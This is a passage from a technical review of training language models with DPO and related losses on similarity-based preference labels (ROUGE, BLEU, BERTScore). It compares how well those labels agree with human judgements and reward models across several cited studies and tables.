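| Rank | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | 4.27% |
| Margin | $0.30\,\delta$ | $0.02\,\delta$ | 3.63% |
| List-wise | $4\,\delta$ | $\delta$ | 3.49% |

The researchers tuned $\delta$ separately for each loss. The last column gives the relative improvement over the fine-tuned model, averaged over four summarisation datasets.

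The fourth loss directly maximises the expected similarity of the candidates, $\sum_i p_i s_i$, where $p_i$ is the candidate's share of their total probability. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of candidate $i$ is $p_i(s_i - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the expected similarity. If the five candidates are equally probable, the derivative is the candidate's score minus the mean score, divided by five, so the update has the same direction as GRPO's. Training with this loss raised ROUGE by 3.47 per cent.

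Zhao, Khalman and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact similarity. That would favor DPO, but the evidence is weak. The averages for the four losses lie within one percentage point of each other, and the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 on one of the four datasets, a set of Reddit posts. A safer reading is that discarding the size of the differences did little harm in these experiments.

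The choice of similarity function mattered little as long as the function used context. Ranking by ROUGE gave a gain of 3.26 per cent, and ranking by decoder vectors gave 3.20 per cent. Ranking by vectors that ignore the surrounding words gave a gain of only 1.64 per cent.

In the final tests, a model with 2 billion parameters improved on all eight datasets, which also covered question answering, question generation and turning structured data into text, but the gains varied widely. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 48.0 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.6 to 49.8 on XSum, a set of BBC articles. The calibrated models also had a slight advantage in the tests, with a search over ten candidates compared with five for the others. Because ROUGE measures resemblance to a human-written text, training on resemblance should raise the scores whether or not readers would prefer the results.

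### From similarity to human feedback

Several of the same researchers soon stopped using the similarity signal. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) state that the original method ranked candidates by similarity, while theirs uses human preferences. The two methods are easy to confuse. In their survey, Winata and colleagues describe SLiC-HF as measuring similarity to given reference sequences, and only later mention that a reward model trained on human preferences can replace the similarity function.

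SLiC-HF keeps the rank loss and adds a fine-tuning term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\} - \lambda \log P(y^* \mid x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which is the ordinary SFT loss on the human-written text $y^*$. That term keeps the model close to its starting point, so SLiC-HF doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers got similar results when they replaced $y^*$ with the model's own best-ranked response, and that version of the method uses no reference answer.

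DPO appeared in the same month and differs from SLiC-HF in the loss a pair has at the start of training. Suppose the chosen response is long and has a log-probability of −120, while the rejected one is short and has −60. With $\delta = 1$, SLiC-HF's rank loss reaches zero only after the gap has shifted by 61 in favor of the chosen response. DPO measures both responses against the reference policy, so this pair starts with a loss of 0.693, as every pair does.

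Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a ranking model on 64,000 human preferences and used it to rank eight sampled summaries per post. After SLiC-HF training, the same ranking model placed the model's summaries above the human-written ones 85.5 per cent of the time, up from 45.0 per cent after fine-tuning alone. Human raters, shown four summaries for each of 100 posts, picked the SLiC-HF summary as best in 73 per cent of cases and the human-written one in 13 per cent.

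On this dataset, people came to like the model's summaries much more even as their similarity to the human-written summaries fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.7 on ROUGE-1 and from 26.8 to 25.5 on ROUGE-L. The model's summaries also grew from 24 to 38 words on average, but raters still preferred them when the researchers compared summaries of similar relative length. A mediocre reference answer can therefore limit what a similarity signal rewards, though the comparison included no model trained on ROUGE rankings, so it doesn't show how raters would have judged one.

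### Samples as each other's reference answers

In translation, researchers have built similarity pairs with no reference answers at all. They borrow from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations of a sentence and outputs the one most similar, on average, to the whole set. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, score each translation $y$ in a set $H$ by

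$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} \text{sim}(y', y),$$

with BLEURT as the similarity measure. Every sample acts as a reference answer for the others. The procedure improves translations but is slow, since 32 samples require 1,024 comparisons for each sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore run it once on a small set of source sentences, turn the rankings into preference pairs, and use DPO to train the model to produce the favoured kind of translation directly.

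They tested BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, on Chinese-to-English news. It scored 60.3 on BLEURT with ordinary decoding and 63.4 with minimum Bayes risk decoding over 32 samples. After DPO, it scored 63.9 with ordinary decoding. COMET, which is more informative here because BLEURT had also supplied the training labels, rose from 77.0 to 78.7. They did not collect human ratings of the translations.

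The results depended heavily on $\beta$. In a separate comparison on the same language pair, $\beta = 0.1$ raised BLEURT, the similarity measure used for the labels, to 64.5 but cut BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9 and COMET from 77.0 to 71.3. The model had started to repeat itself, which BLEURT evidently did not penalize enough. With $\beta = 0.7$, BLEU stayed at 16.4 and COMET rose to 77.7, but BLEURT reached only 63.3, so choosing by BLEURT alone would have favored the repetitive model.

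The method can also fail when the model is already good. BLOOMZ-mt with extra fine-tuning on French-to-English translation fell from 86.6 to 83.4 on COMET after DPO. Minimum Bayes risk decoding had barely changed that model's COMET score, so the model had little to learn from the preference pairs.

### What average similarity favours

For sentence-embedding similarity, a short calculation shows what such training optimises. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the vector of a response and $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_K$ the vectors of $K$ reference answers, all scaled to length 1 so that each cosine is a dot product. The average similarity is then

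$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m} = \lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{v}_k.$$

The length of $\mathbf{m}$ is the same for every response, so the winner is the response whose vector is closest in direction to the average. That response need not be close to any single reference answer.

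Suppose a user asks how to travel between two cities. One reference answer recommends the train, the other recommends flying, and their vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. A copy of either answer has an average similarity of (1 + 0)/2, or 0.50. A response whose vector lies halfway between them, perhaps because it recommends neither clearly, has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so its average is higher than that of either good answer. If the score were the highest similarity instead of the average, the copies would score 1.00 and the halfway response 0.71.

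When the samples serve as reference answers, $\mathbf{m}$ is the model's own average output. Suppose that five of eight translations share an error, the other three are correct, and the vectors for the two kinds are again at right angles. The erroneous translations score 5/8 and the correct ones 3/8, so DPO trains the model towards the error. Yang and colleagues warn that their method could similarly amplify undesirable language already present in the model. The algebra is exact only for the cosine of whole-text vectors. BLEURT and BERTScore don't reduce to a dot product with an average, though averaging their scores over many texts probably favours typical responses too.

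Averaging matters even when each prompt has a single reference answer, because another writer would have produced a different one. If the reward is the cosine similarity, its average over possible writers is a dot product with the mean embedding of their answers. DPO instead depends on how often each response is closer to the reference. Suppose response A is closer than B to 60 per cent of the possible reference answers, but only by 0.02, while B is closer to the other 40 per cent by 0.20. B's average similarity is higher by 0.068, but DPO favours A because A is the chosen response in most of the pairs.

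### Which pairs to keep

Five responses can form ten pairs, and some are more useful than others. Yang and colleagues compared four rules for choosing pairs. The table shows the pairs each rule would select from the earlier scores, followed by the BLEURT results on Chinese-to-English translation.

| Rule | Pairs from the five scores | BLEURT, 8 samples | BLEURT, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 0.71 > 0.41 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
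| Best, middle and worst | 0.71 > 0.62, 0.62 > 0.41 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| All neighbours in the ranking | 0.71 > 0.64, 0.64 > 0.62, 0.62 > 0.58, 0.58 > 0.41 | 62.5 | 60.4 |
| Fixed distance in the ranking (here 2) | 0.71 > 0.62, 0.62 > 0.41 | 62.3 | 62.9 |

Pairing all neighbours did worst with 32 samples, where most of the pairs have nearly equal scores. DPO ignores the size of the score gap, so it treats a pair scored 0.64 and 0.62 the same as one scored 0.71 and 0.41, and the near-ties can outweigh the clearer pairs. Dropping pairs below a minimum gap is a simple way to restore some of that information.

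Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest isn't always best either. When Xiao and colleagues did this while increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, performance on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined. They then trained 84 models, testing 21 pairs of positions in the score distribution on each of four starting models. In most cases, the best results came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points more than pairing the extremes. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6 per cent.

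Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 samples is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of five is about 1.2 below. Very poor responses may be so easy to reject that the model learns little from them. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from five random samples and the chosen one from the full set. Whether this works with similarity scores is uncertain, because the lowest-scoring response may be a good answer in unusual words, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

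Similarity can also help select pairs of responses for people to label. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine similarity between two responses to the same prompt to choose these pairs, with no reference answer. The cosine can't show which response is better because it is the same whichever response comes first.

They split the pairs in Anthropic HH into an "easy" half, whose responses are less similar, and a "hard" half, whose responses are more similar, and kept the existing labels. A GPT-4 judge then compared each DPO-trained model with its fine-tuned starting point. For Llama-2-7B on harmlessness prompts, the model trained on easy pairs won 72 per cent of the comparisons, against 66 per cent for hard pairs and 67 per cent for a random half. With 100 prompts and a standard error of more than 4 points, that difference could be due to chance, but easy pairs came first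 in all six combinations of model and task. A plausible explanation is that hard pairs contain more labelling errors, since GPT-4 agreed with the original labels more often on easy pairs.

The two uses of similarity are related through geometry. For vectors of length 1, the difference between two responses' similarities to any reference answer can't exceed the distance between the responses:

$$|\mathbf{u}_A\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}_B\cdot\mathbf{v}| \le \lVert\mathbf{u}_A-\mathbf{u}_B\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\cos(\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_B)}$$

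If two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each other, their scores differ by at most 0.20, whatever the reference answer. REAL's easy pairs can therefore have a wide gap in score, but they don't always. Two responses can be far apart and still be equally close to the reference answer. A person may clearly prefer one of them, but their similarity scores give no basis for labeling either as better.

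## How often do similarity labels agree with human judgements?

Researchers can test a similarity signal without training a model. They take pairs of responses that people have already compared and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where the signal scores the preferred response higher. If there are no ties, guessing gives 50 per cent. Even an ideal measure would fall short of 100 per cent, because people disagree with one another. For example, if a single vote matched the majority view 80 per cent of the time, a measure that always matched the majority would agree with only 80 per cent of votes.

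### BLEU on Chatbot Arena

Chang and colleagues started from a published set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two responses and one user's vote. They dropped ties, very short texts and texts longer than 512 tokens, then drew a random sample of about 900. Nine language models wrote reference answers. Some refused certain prompts, which left 889 pairs.

| Rule for choosing a response | Agreement with users |
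|---|---|
| Higher BLEU, reference answer from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| Higher BLEU, reference answer from Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| Higher BLEU, reference answer from Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| Higher BLEU, five reference answers | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

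The paper reports the larger reward model's agreement with human judgements as 75.6 per cent in the introduction and 77.6 per cent in the section that describes the test, and its appendix doesn't show which is right. If the lower figure is right, the larger reward model did slightly worse than the smaller one, and BLEU trailed the larger model by 1.4 points instead of 3.4. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1.4-point gap could easily be chance and a 3.4-point gap is borderline.

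Choosing the longer response is a more useful baseline than guessing, since users tend to favour longer responses. BLEU with five reference answers beat this baseline by 9 points. BLEU also accounts for length through its brevity penalty, so Chang and colleagues tested the penalty and the n-gram precision separately. Neither alone reached high agreement with human judgements.

### What moves the agreement rate

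Agreement with human judgements depends on which model writes the reference answers. With answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, BLEU agreed with human judgements less often than simply picking the longer response did. A weak model makes more mistakes, and BLEU favours responses that share them. But Claude-3.7-Sonnet's answers produced higher agreement than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, even though Claude ranked eleventh on Chatbot Arena at the time and Gemini ranked first.

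The likely reason for Gemini's low agreement is that its answers were much longer than the responses. The correlation of −0.78 between length mismatch and agreement supports this, though it is based on only nine writers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.24, so the correlation is probably negative, but its size is uncertain.

Agreement rose as the number of reference answers increased to five, but each step also added a new writer. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and the larger sets added o4-mini, then Claude, then Qwen-Max. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Claude, whose answers alone gave over 72 per cent agreement. Some may also come from length, because the brevity penalty usually stops depending on Gemini's long answer once the set includes a shorter one. Testing five answers from a single writer would help to separate these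 effects. Using all five writers added at most about 2 percentage points over the best single writer.

Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 18,219 conversations, using Claude's answers as the reference and a language model to sort the prompts into six domains. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent mathematical expressions, such as "1/2" and "0.5", may not match as words. The researchers also suspect that the software that splits text into words handles equations badly, along with languages that don't put spaces between words. If a whole Chinese sentence counts as one word, changing a single character removes the match. Only 278 of the conversations were in the multilingual domain, so the estimate for it is imprecise.

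When Claude wrote the reference answer, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L all agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. On these conversations, agreement depended more on who wrote the reference answer than on the similarity formula.

Chang and colleagues also combined BLEU with a reward model. They expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean, then averaged the two. With one reference answer from Claude, the combination agreed with users more often than BLEU or the reward model did alone.

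Averaging the two scores doesn't necessarily improve on the reward model alone. If BLEU is right on 72 per cent of pairs, the reward model is right on 77 per cent, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 per cent of pairs, and the reward model is right in 57 per cent of those disagreements. When they disagree, the average matches whichever score has the wider standardised gap, so it beats the reward model only if that score is right more than 57 per cent of the time. The improvement therefore suggests that the size of the gap, which DPO discards, helps predict how reliable a label is.

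### BERTScore and METEOR against a reward model

The test in RefAlign resembles training more closely, because the responses to be ranked come from one model. Zhao and colleagues took 200 prompts each from OpenOrca, Anthropic HH and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. A model wrote three responses to each prompt, and the researchers added a fourth that was meant to be bad. For OpenOrca it was the word "none", and for the other two datasets it was a response that people had rejected.

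A similarity measure and a learned reward model each chose one of the four as the best. GPT-4o then compared the two choices twice, in opposite orders. The last column below excludes ties.

| Similarity measure | Model that wrote the responses | Similarity wins | Tie | Reward model wins | Similarity's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | Zephyr-7B | 13.8% | 49.9% | 36.3% | 28% |
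| METEOR | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 49.2% | 35.3% | 31% |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa encoder | Zephyr-7B | 23.8% | 49.0% | 27.2% | 47% |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa encoder | Mistral-7B | 20.2% | 53.5% | 26.3% | 43% |
| BERTScore, BART encoder | Zephyr-7B | 16.5% | 47.3% | 36.2% | 31% |
| BERTScore, BART encoder | Mistral-7B | 22.0% | 56.5% | 21.5% | 51% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that BERTScore won or tied in roughly 70 per cent of cases. By the same count, the reward model won or tied in 76 to 80 per cent of its comparisons with the DeBERTa version. About half of all cases were ties, which occurred when both methods picked the same response, when GPT-4o rated their picks equally good, or when GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the responses. Two methods choosing at random among the three real responses would pick the same one a third of the time, so many of the ties are weak evidence of BERTScore's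 quality.

In the decided cases, METEOR lost clearly and BERTScore with DeBERTa lost narrowly. BERTScore with BART lost badly on Zephyr's responses but tied on Mistral's, so results from one encoder and one model may not generalise. Zhao and colleagues later used the BART version as the reward in their general preference training.

The reward model in the RefAlign test was also fairly weak by current standards, since it was built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with two newer reward models, which ranked 4th and 11th on the RewardBench leaderboard. Because GPT-4o was the judge in the RefAlign test, the results measure agreement with a language model's preferences, which can differ from people's.

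### Closer comparisons

In *HREF* (2024), Lyu, Wang and colleagues collected 438 instructions with human-written reference answers and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 32 models. They paired every response with one from Llama-3.1-405B. To remove the advantage that longer responses have on Chatbot Arena, they balanced the sample so that about half the responses were longer than Llama's and half were shorter. Four people judged each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the reference answer.

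The researchers compared each method's choice with the most common choice among three of the four annotators, and averaged the results over the four possible groups of three. Random choice scored 48.2 per cent, which is below half because annotators could declare a tie. Picking the longer response scored 43.1, ROUGE 60.3 and sentence-embedding similarity 62.5. A single annotator matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0 per cent of the time, so embedding similarity's improvement over random choice was about three quarters of a human annotator's. Embedding similarity also scored higher than GPT-4 judging without a reference answer (59.4), but lower than Llama-3.1-70B, the best judge of that kind (66.2).

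| Task | ROUGE | Embedding similarity | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 70.3% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 61.0% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| Extraction | 65.0% | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Rewriting | 70.4% | 64.8% | 69.9% |
| Generation, such as poems | 58.0% | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| Classification | 50.0% | 61.9% | 69.8% |
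| Summarisation | 55.0% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Open questions | 57.3% | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Synthesis of several documents | 61.5% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | 52.4% | 48.4% | 62.6% |

Each task has about 160 pairs on average, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is much larger. On fact checking, embedding similarity did as well as a human annotator. On brainstorming it was barely better than random choice (46.3 per cent), presumably because two good lists of ideas need not have anything in common. On open questions, picking the shorter response scored 61.6 per cent, above the annotators' 59.5, so the fact that similarity compares well with the annotators there is weak evidence that its labels are good.

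Lyu and colleagues also tried model-written reference answers. Embedding similarity agreed with people more often when the references were written by a model than when they were written by humans, while LLM judges showed the opposite pattern. One possible explanation for the embedding result is that two models' responses are both similar in phrasing and layout to a third model's answer, so style accounts for less of the difference in their scores.

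*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found a similar divide between tasks. ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings on WikiEval, a set of factual questions with closed answers, but poorly on Antique, whose questions are open-ended.

The hardest test used pairs chosen to be close in quality. Fan, Ling and colleagues built *LFQA-E* (2024) from forum answers with similar numbers of upvotes, exam answers with similar marks, and answers from two models of comparable ability. Experts compared each pair with a reference answer and chose the response that covered more of its key information, or declared a tie. On the 6,130 English pairs, ROUGE-1 matched the experts 55.5 per cent of the time and BERTScore 54.1 per cent. The two reward models that Chang and colleagues tested matched them 54.4 and 56.0 per cent of the time, far below their results on Chatbot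 Arena. On the 1,193 Chinese pairs, BERTScore agreed with the experts 52.4 per cent of the time, ROUGE-1 49.7 per cent, and a rule based on length alone 52.6 per cent.

Part of this drop occurs because a measure that returns a number to three decimal places almost never gives two responses the same score, so nearly every pair that the experts called a tie counts as an error. The result is still discouraging for similarity measures, because the experts were judging how much information a response shared with the reference answer, which is what these measures are supposed to estimate. Auto-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate responses, matched the experts on 66.8 per cent of the English pairs, so better answers were often recognisable.

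Similarity did better in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German. Across 45 solutions, 30 by people and 15 by language models, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades given by human reviewers who didn't know who had written what. ROUGE had 0.68. BERTScore, available only for the 15 model-written solutions, had 0.59. These are grades for single texts, but a correlation $r$ can be converted into a rate for pairs if the grades and scores follow a joint normal distribution:

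$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.70$, BLEU would put 75 per cent of random pairs in the same order as the graders, close to its agreement rate on Chatbot Arena. The sample is small, and many random pairs differ widely in quality.

### Pairs sampled from one model

The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair come from different models, whereas those in a training pair usually come from the same model, so agreement with human judgements could be much lower on training pairs. For example, if users preferred the stronger model's response 70 per cent of the time, a measure that only detected which model was stronger would agree with them on 70 per cent of the pairs. On two responses from the same model, it would do no better than chance. BLEU may work partly in this way, because a reference answer from a strong model probably resembles other strong models'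 answers in layout and level of detail.

A judge can agree closely with people about whole models but less reliably about individual responses. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, compared an LLM judge with people on answers of similar length. The judge's scores for whole models had a correlation of about 0.90 with people's, but its AUC on individual pairs was only about 0.70 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). The judge was a language model, not a similarity measure, but averaging over many responses would also hide a similarity measure's errors.

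Responses from the same model also tend to be closer in quality. In the normal model above, if the quality gaps between responses halve while the errors in the similarity score stay the same size, agreement falls from 75 per cent to about 65 per cent. If the gaps shrink to a quarter of their original size, it falls to about 58 per cent.

However, the errors may shrink too, because two samples from one model usually share a style, so differences in style distort the comparison less. Developers also tend to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which gives wider gaps than a random pair. But Chang and colleagues removed the conversations that users called ties, whereas a training pipeline labels such pairs like any others unless developers set a minimum gap.

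Only RefAlign's test ranks several samples from one model, and it doesn't include a rate of agreement with people. It is also unclear how well such a rate predicts the results of training. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reference answers from five writers, the correlation between a writer's agreement rate and the trained model's benchmark score was 0.34. They call this moderately strong, but with only five writers, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

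## Does direct preference optimisation on similarity labels match a learned reward model?

In the most direct test so far, DPO on similarity labels did not match DPO on labels from a learned reward model. Shi and colleagues trained the same two models with DPO several times, changing only the method that picked the chosen and rejected responses. Picking them with ROUGE or BERTScore gave better results than fine-tuning alone, but picking them with a learned reward model gave a larger improvement.

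The 60,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset for comparing preference methods, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the Tülu 3 data, then put both models through SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each model then wrote five responses to every prompt, and the ones the scorer rated highest and lowest formed the DPO pair.

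The researchers compared five scorers. The first averaged ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, the second was BERTScore, and the third was ArmoRM, a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters. The last two used the fine-tuned model as an LLM judge of its own responses, once without the reference answer and once with it. For each scorer, the researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1 and reported the best result. This makes the comparison fairer, since Yang and colleagues found that a poor choice of $\beta$ could turn a gain into a loss in translation.

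| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no SFT on reference answers | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on reference answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
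| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| SFT, then DPO with own judge, no reference answer | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with own judge, reference answer shown | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The reported margins of error are below 1 point on AlpacaEval and mostly between 2 and 3 points on Arena-Hard. BERTScore beat ROUGE on AlpacaEval with both models, but the two metrics were too close to separate on Arena-Hard.

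### How much of the gain similarity recovers

ArmoRM's improvement over SFT gives a yardstick for the other scorers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with similarity} - \text{score after SFT}}{\text{score with ArmoRM} - \text{score after SFT}}$$

For Llama on AlpacaEval, BERTScore added 4.9 points and ArmoRM added 20.0, so BERTScore recovered about 25 per cent of the gain.

| Scorer | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
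|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 13% | 60% | 12% | 69% |
| BERTScore | 25% | 66% | 36% | 51% |
| Own judge, no reference answer | 68% | 71% | 91% | 97% |
| Own judge, reference answer shown | 96% | 101% | 118% | 112% |

The Arena-Hard shares are imprecise. Treating the reported margins as independent 95 per cent intervals gives a range of roughly 48 to 83 per cent for BERTScore with Llama and 33 to 69 per cent with Qwen. The AlpacaEval ranges are much narrower, at 21 to 28 per cent with Llama and 32 to 40 per cent with Qwen. None of these ranges accounts for differences between training runs. For ArmoRM with Llama on Arena-Hard, the paper reports a margin of only 0.7 points, which is identical to the AlpacaEval margin beside it and probably a copying error. The calculation instead uses a margin typical of the other Arena-Hard scores.

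These shares are roughly what one would expect from the agreement rates of similarity measures. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so a wrong label cancels a right one. If a scorer labels a fraction $a$ of pairs correctly, the net push in the right direction is proportional to $2a - 1$. Suppose ArmoRM agrees with the benchmark's judge on 75 per cent of pairs, which gives a net push of 0.50. To recover 25 to 66 per cent of ArmoRM's gain, a scorer would then need to agree with the judge on only 56 to 66 per cent of pairs. This assumes that benchmark gains are proportional to the net push and that the wrong labels are random. But similarity makes systematic errors, such as favouring familiar wording, and a model can learn those too.

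The self-judging results weaken the case for similarity, because self-judging needed no new preference data either. Even without a reference answer, the model's own judgements scored higher than BERTScore in all four columns, though the lead for Llama on Arena-Hard was under a point. Judging does take more compute, since it requires twice as many evaluations, each by a much larger model than BERTScore's encoder.

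Similarity looks better when compared with a reward model used without reference answers. SFT followed by DPO with BERTScore beat DPO with ArmoRM from the starting model in every column, by between 6 and 23 points. On AlpacaEval, SFT alone accounts for about half of that lead with Llama and most of it with Qwen. But with Qwen on Arena-Hard, SFT alone scored 2 points below ArmoRM, and adding BERTScore labels put the model 6 points ahead. Ranking by similarity after SFT was therefore worthwhile for a developer who has good answers but no reward model, though a developer who has both gets much more from using the reward model.

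### Why the share differs between the benchmarks

The shares are larger on Arena-Hard mainly because similarity does better there. With Llama, BERTScore's gain rises from 4.9 points on AlpacaEval to 10.8 on Arena-Hard, while ArmoRM's falls only from 20.0 to 16.4. Shi and colleagues don't explain this difference, so the following explanations are conjectures.

The mix of tasks may explain this. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the prompts by type and found more open-ended requests in AlpacaEval and more coding and mathematics in Arena-Hard. A coding question often has a narrow range of good answers, so a response that differs greatly from the reference answer is more likely to be wrong. Results from the self-judging models give some support to this explanation. Showing the judge a reference answer helped substantially on coding and mathematics with both starting models but had less effect on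 creative tasks with Qwen. Chang and colleagues' results support it only in part, because BLEU came close to reward models on code but did poorly on mathematics. Separate scores by task for the ROUGE and BERTScore models would help settle the question.

Response length could also contribute. If similarity to DeepSeek-V3's answers favours longer responses, the trained models will write more, and AlpacaEval's length correction will remove some of the benefit. Without that correction, longer responses would raise a benchmark's scores because LLM judges prefer them. AlpacaEval also used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, while Arena-Hard used GPT-4o, and the two may differ in how much they favour responses close to DeepSeek-V3's style.

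### What the comparison leaves open

Both models are small by current standards. A stronger model makes fewer serious mistakes, so its best and worst samples may both be correct and differ mostly in presentation. Similarity labels might then achieve a smaller share of the reward model's gain, but nobody has tested this with the same experimental design.

LLM judges also produced all the scores. They rate DeepSeek-V3 highly (84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard). Almost any training that makes a model write more like DeepSeek-V3 should therefore raise its score, though people might value the resemblance less.

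The study applied the similarity labels only after SFT on the same answers, never directly to the starting models. The effect of this order is hard to predict. SFT brought the samples closer to the reference answers, which may have left smaller differences in similarity to rank them by. It may also have made the samples more alike in style, so that the remaining differences were more about content.

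Truncation may also have hurt BERTScore. The SFT stage used examples of up to 2,048 tokens, so if the encoder cut off its input at 512 tokens, BERTScore would have compared only the beginnings of long responses.

The reference answers came from a very capable model. Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, but only for SFT and the two self-judging scorers.

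| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 answers | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini answers | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 answers | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Then DPO, own judge, no reference answer | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Then DPO, own judge, reference answer shown | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

On AlpacaEval, using the weaker reference answers lowered the score after SFT by 25 points, and DPO never made up the difference. On Arena-Hard, DPO with the reference-guided judge and the weaker answers finished within half a point of the result with DeepSeek-V3's answers. ROUGE and BERTScore might depend more on the quality of the reference answers, because they compare an output with the whole reference, including any mistakes that an LLM judge can disregard.

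The experiment also had no control with randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how much of the similarity gain came from the labels. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) suggests that such a control matters. Its method uses random choice to build pairs, yet it still produced small gains for models that write reports on chest X-rays. In five settings, a composite score of clinical quality rose by 0.6 to 2.6 per cent, while BLEU changed by at most 0.004. Those gains are far smaller than those from BERTScore labels in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

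### Reconstructing text from activations

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report a more discouraging result in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a paper on interpreting language models. They train a second model to reconstruct a short text from the first model's activation at the last token alone. An activation is a list of numbers that a model computes at one of its layers while processing a token. The original text serves as the reference answer. This task should suit a similarity signal unusually well, because the ideal output is the reference answer itself and there are no equally good alternatives to penalise.

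The researchers trained the reconstructing model with SFT, then sampled eight reconstructions per text and compared different ways of choosing DPO pairs. One used BERTScore F1 against the original text. The others used questions about the text, which Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, answered after reading only the reconstruction. It then graded its answers against the original. "Gist" questions were about the main point, and "detail" questions were usually about a specific fact.

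They matched the training sets in size, at about 18,000 pairs each, and kept the BERTScore pairs with the widest gaps. The texts had at most 64 tokens, so truncation wasn't a problem. They tested each model on 1,560 new texts.

| Labels used for DPO | BERTScore F1 | Gist score | Detail score | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
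| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |
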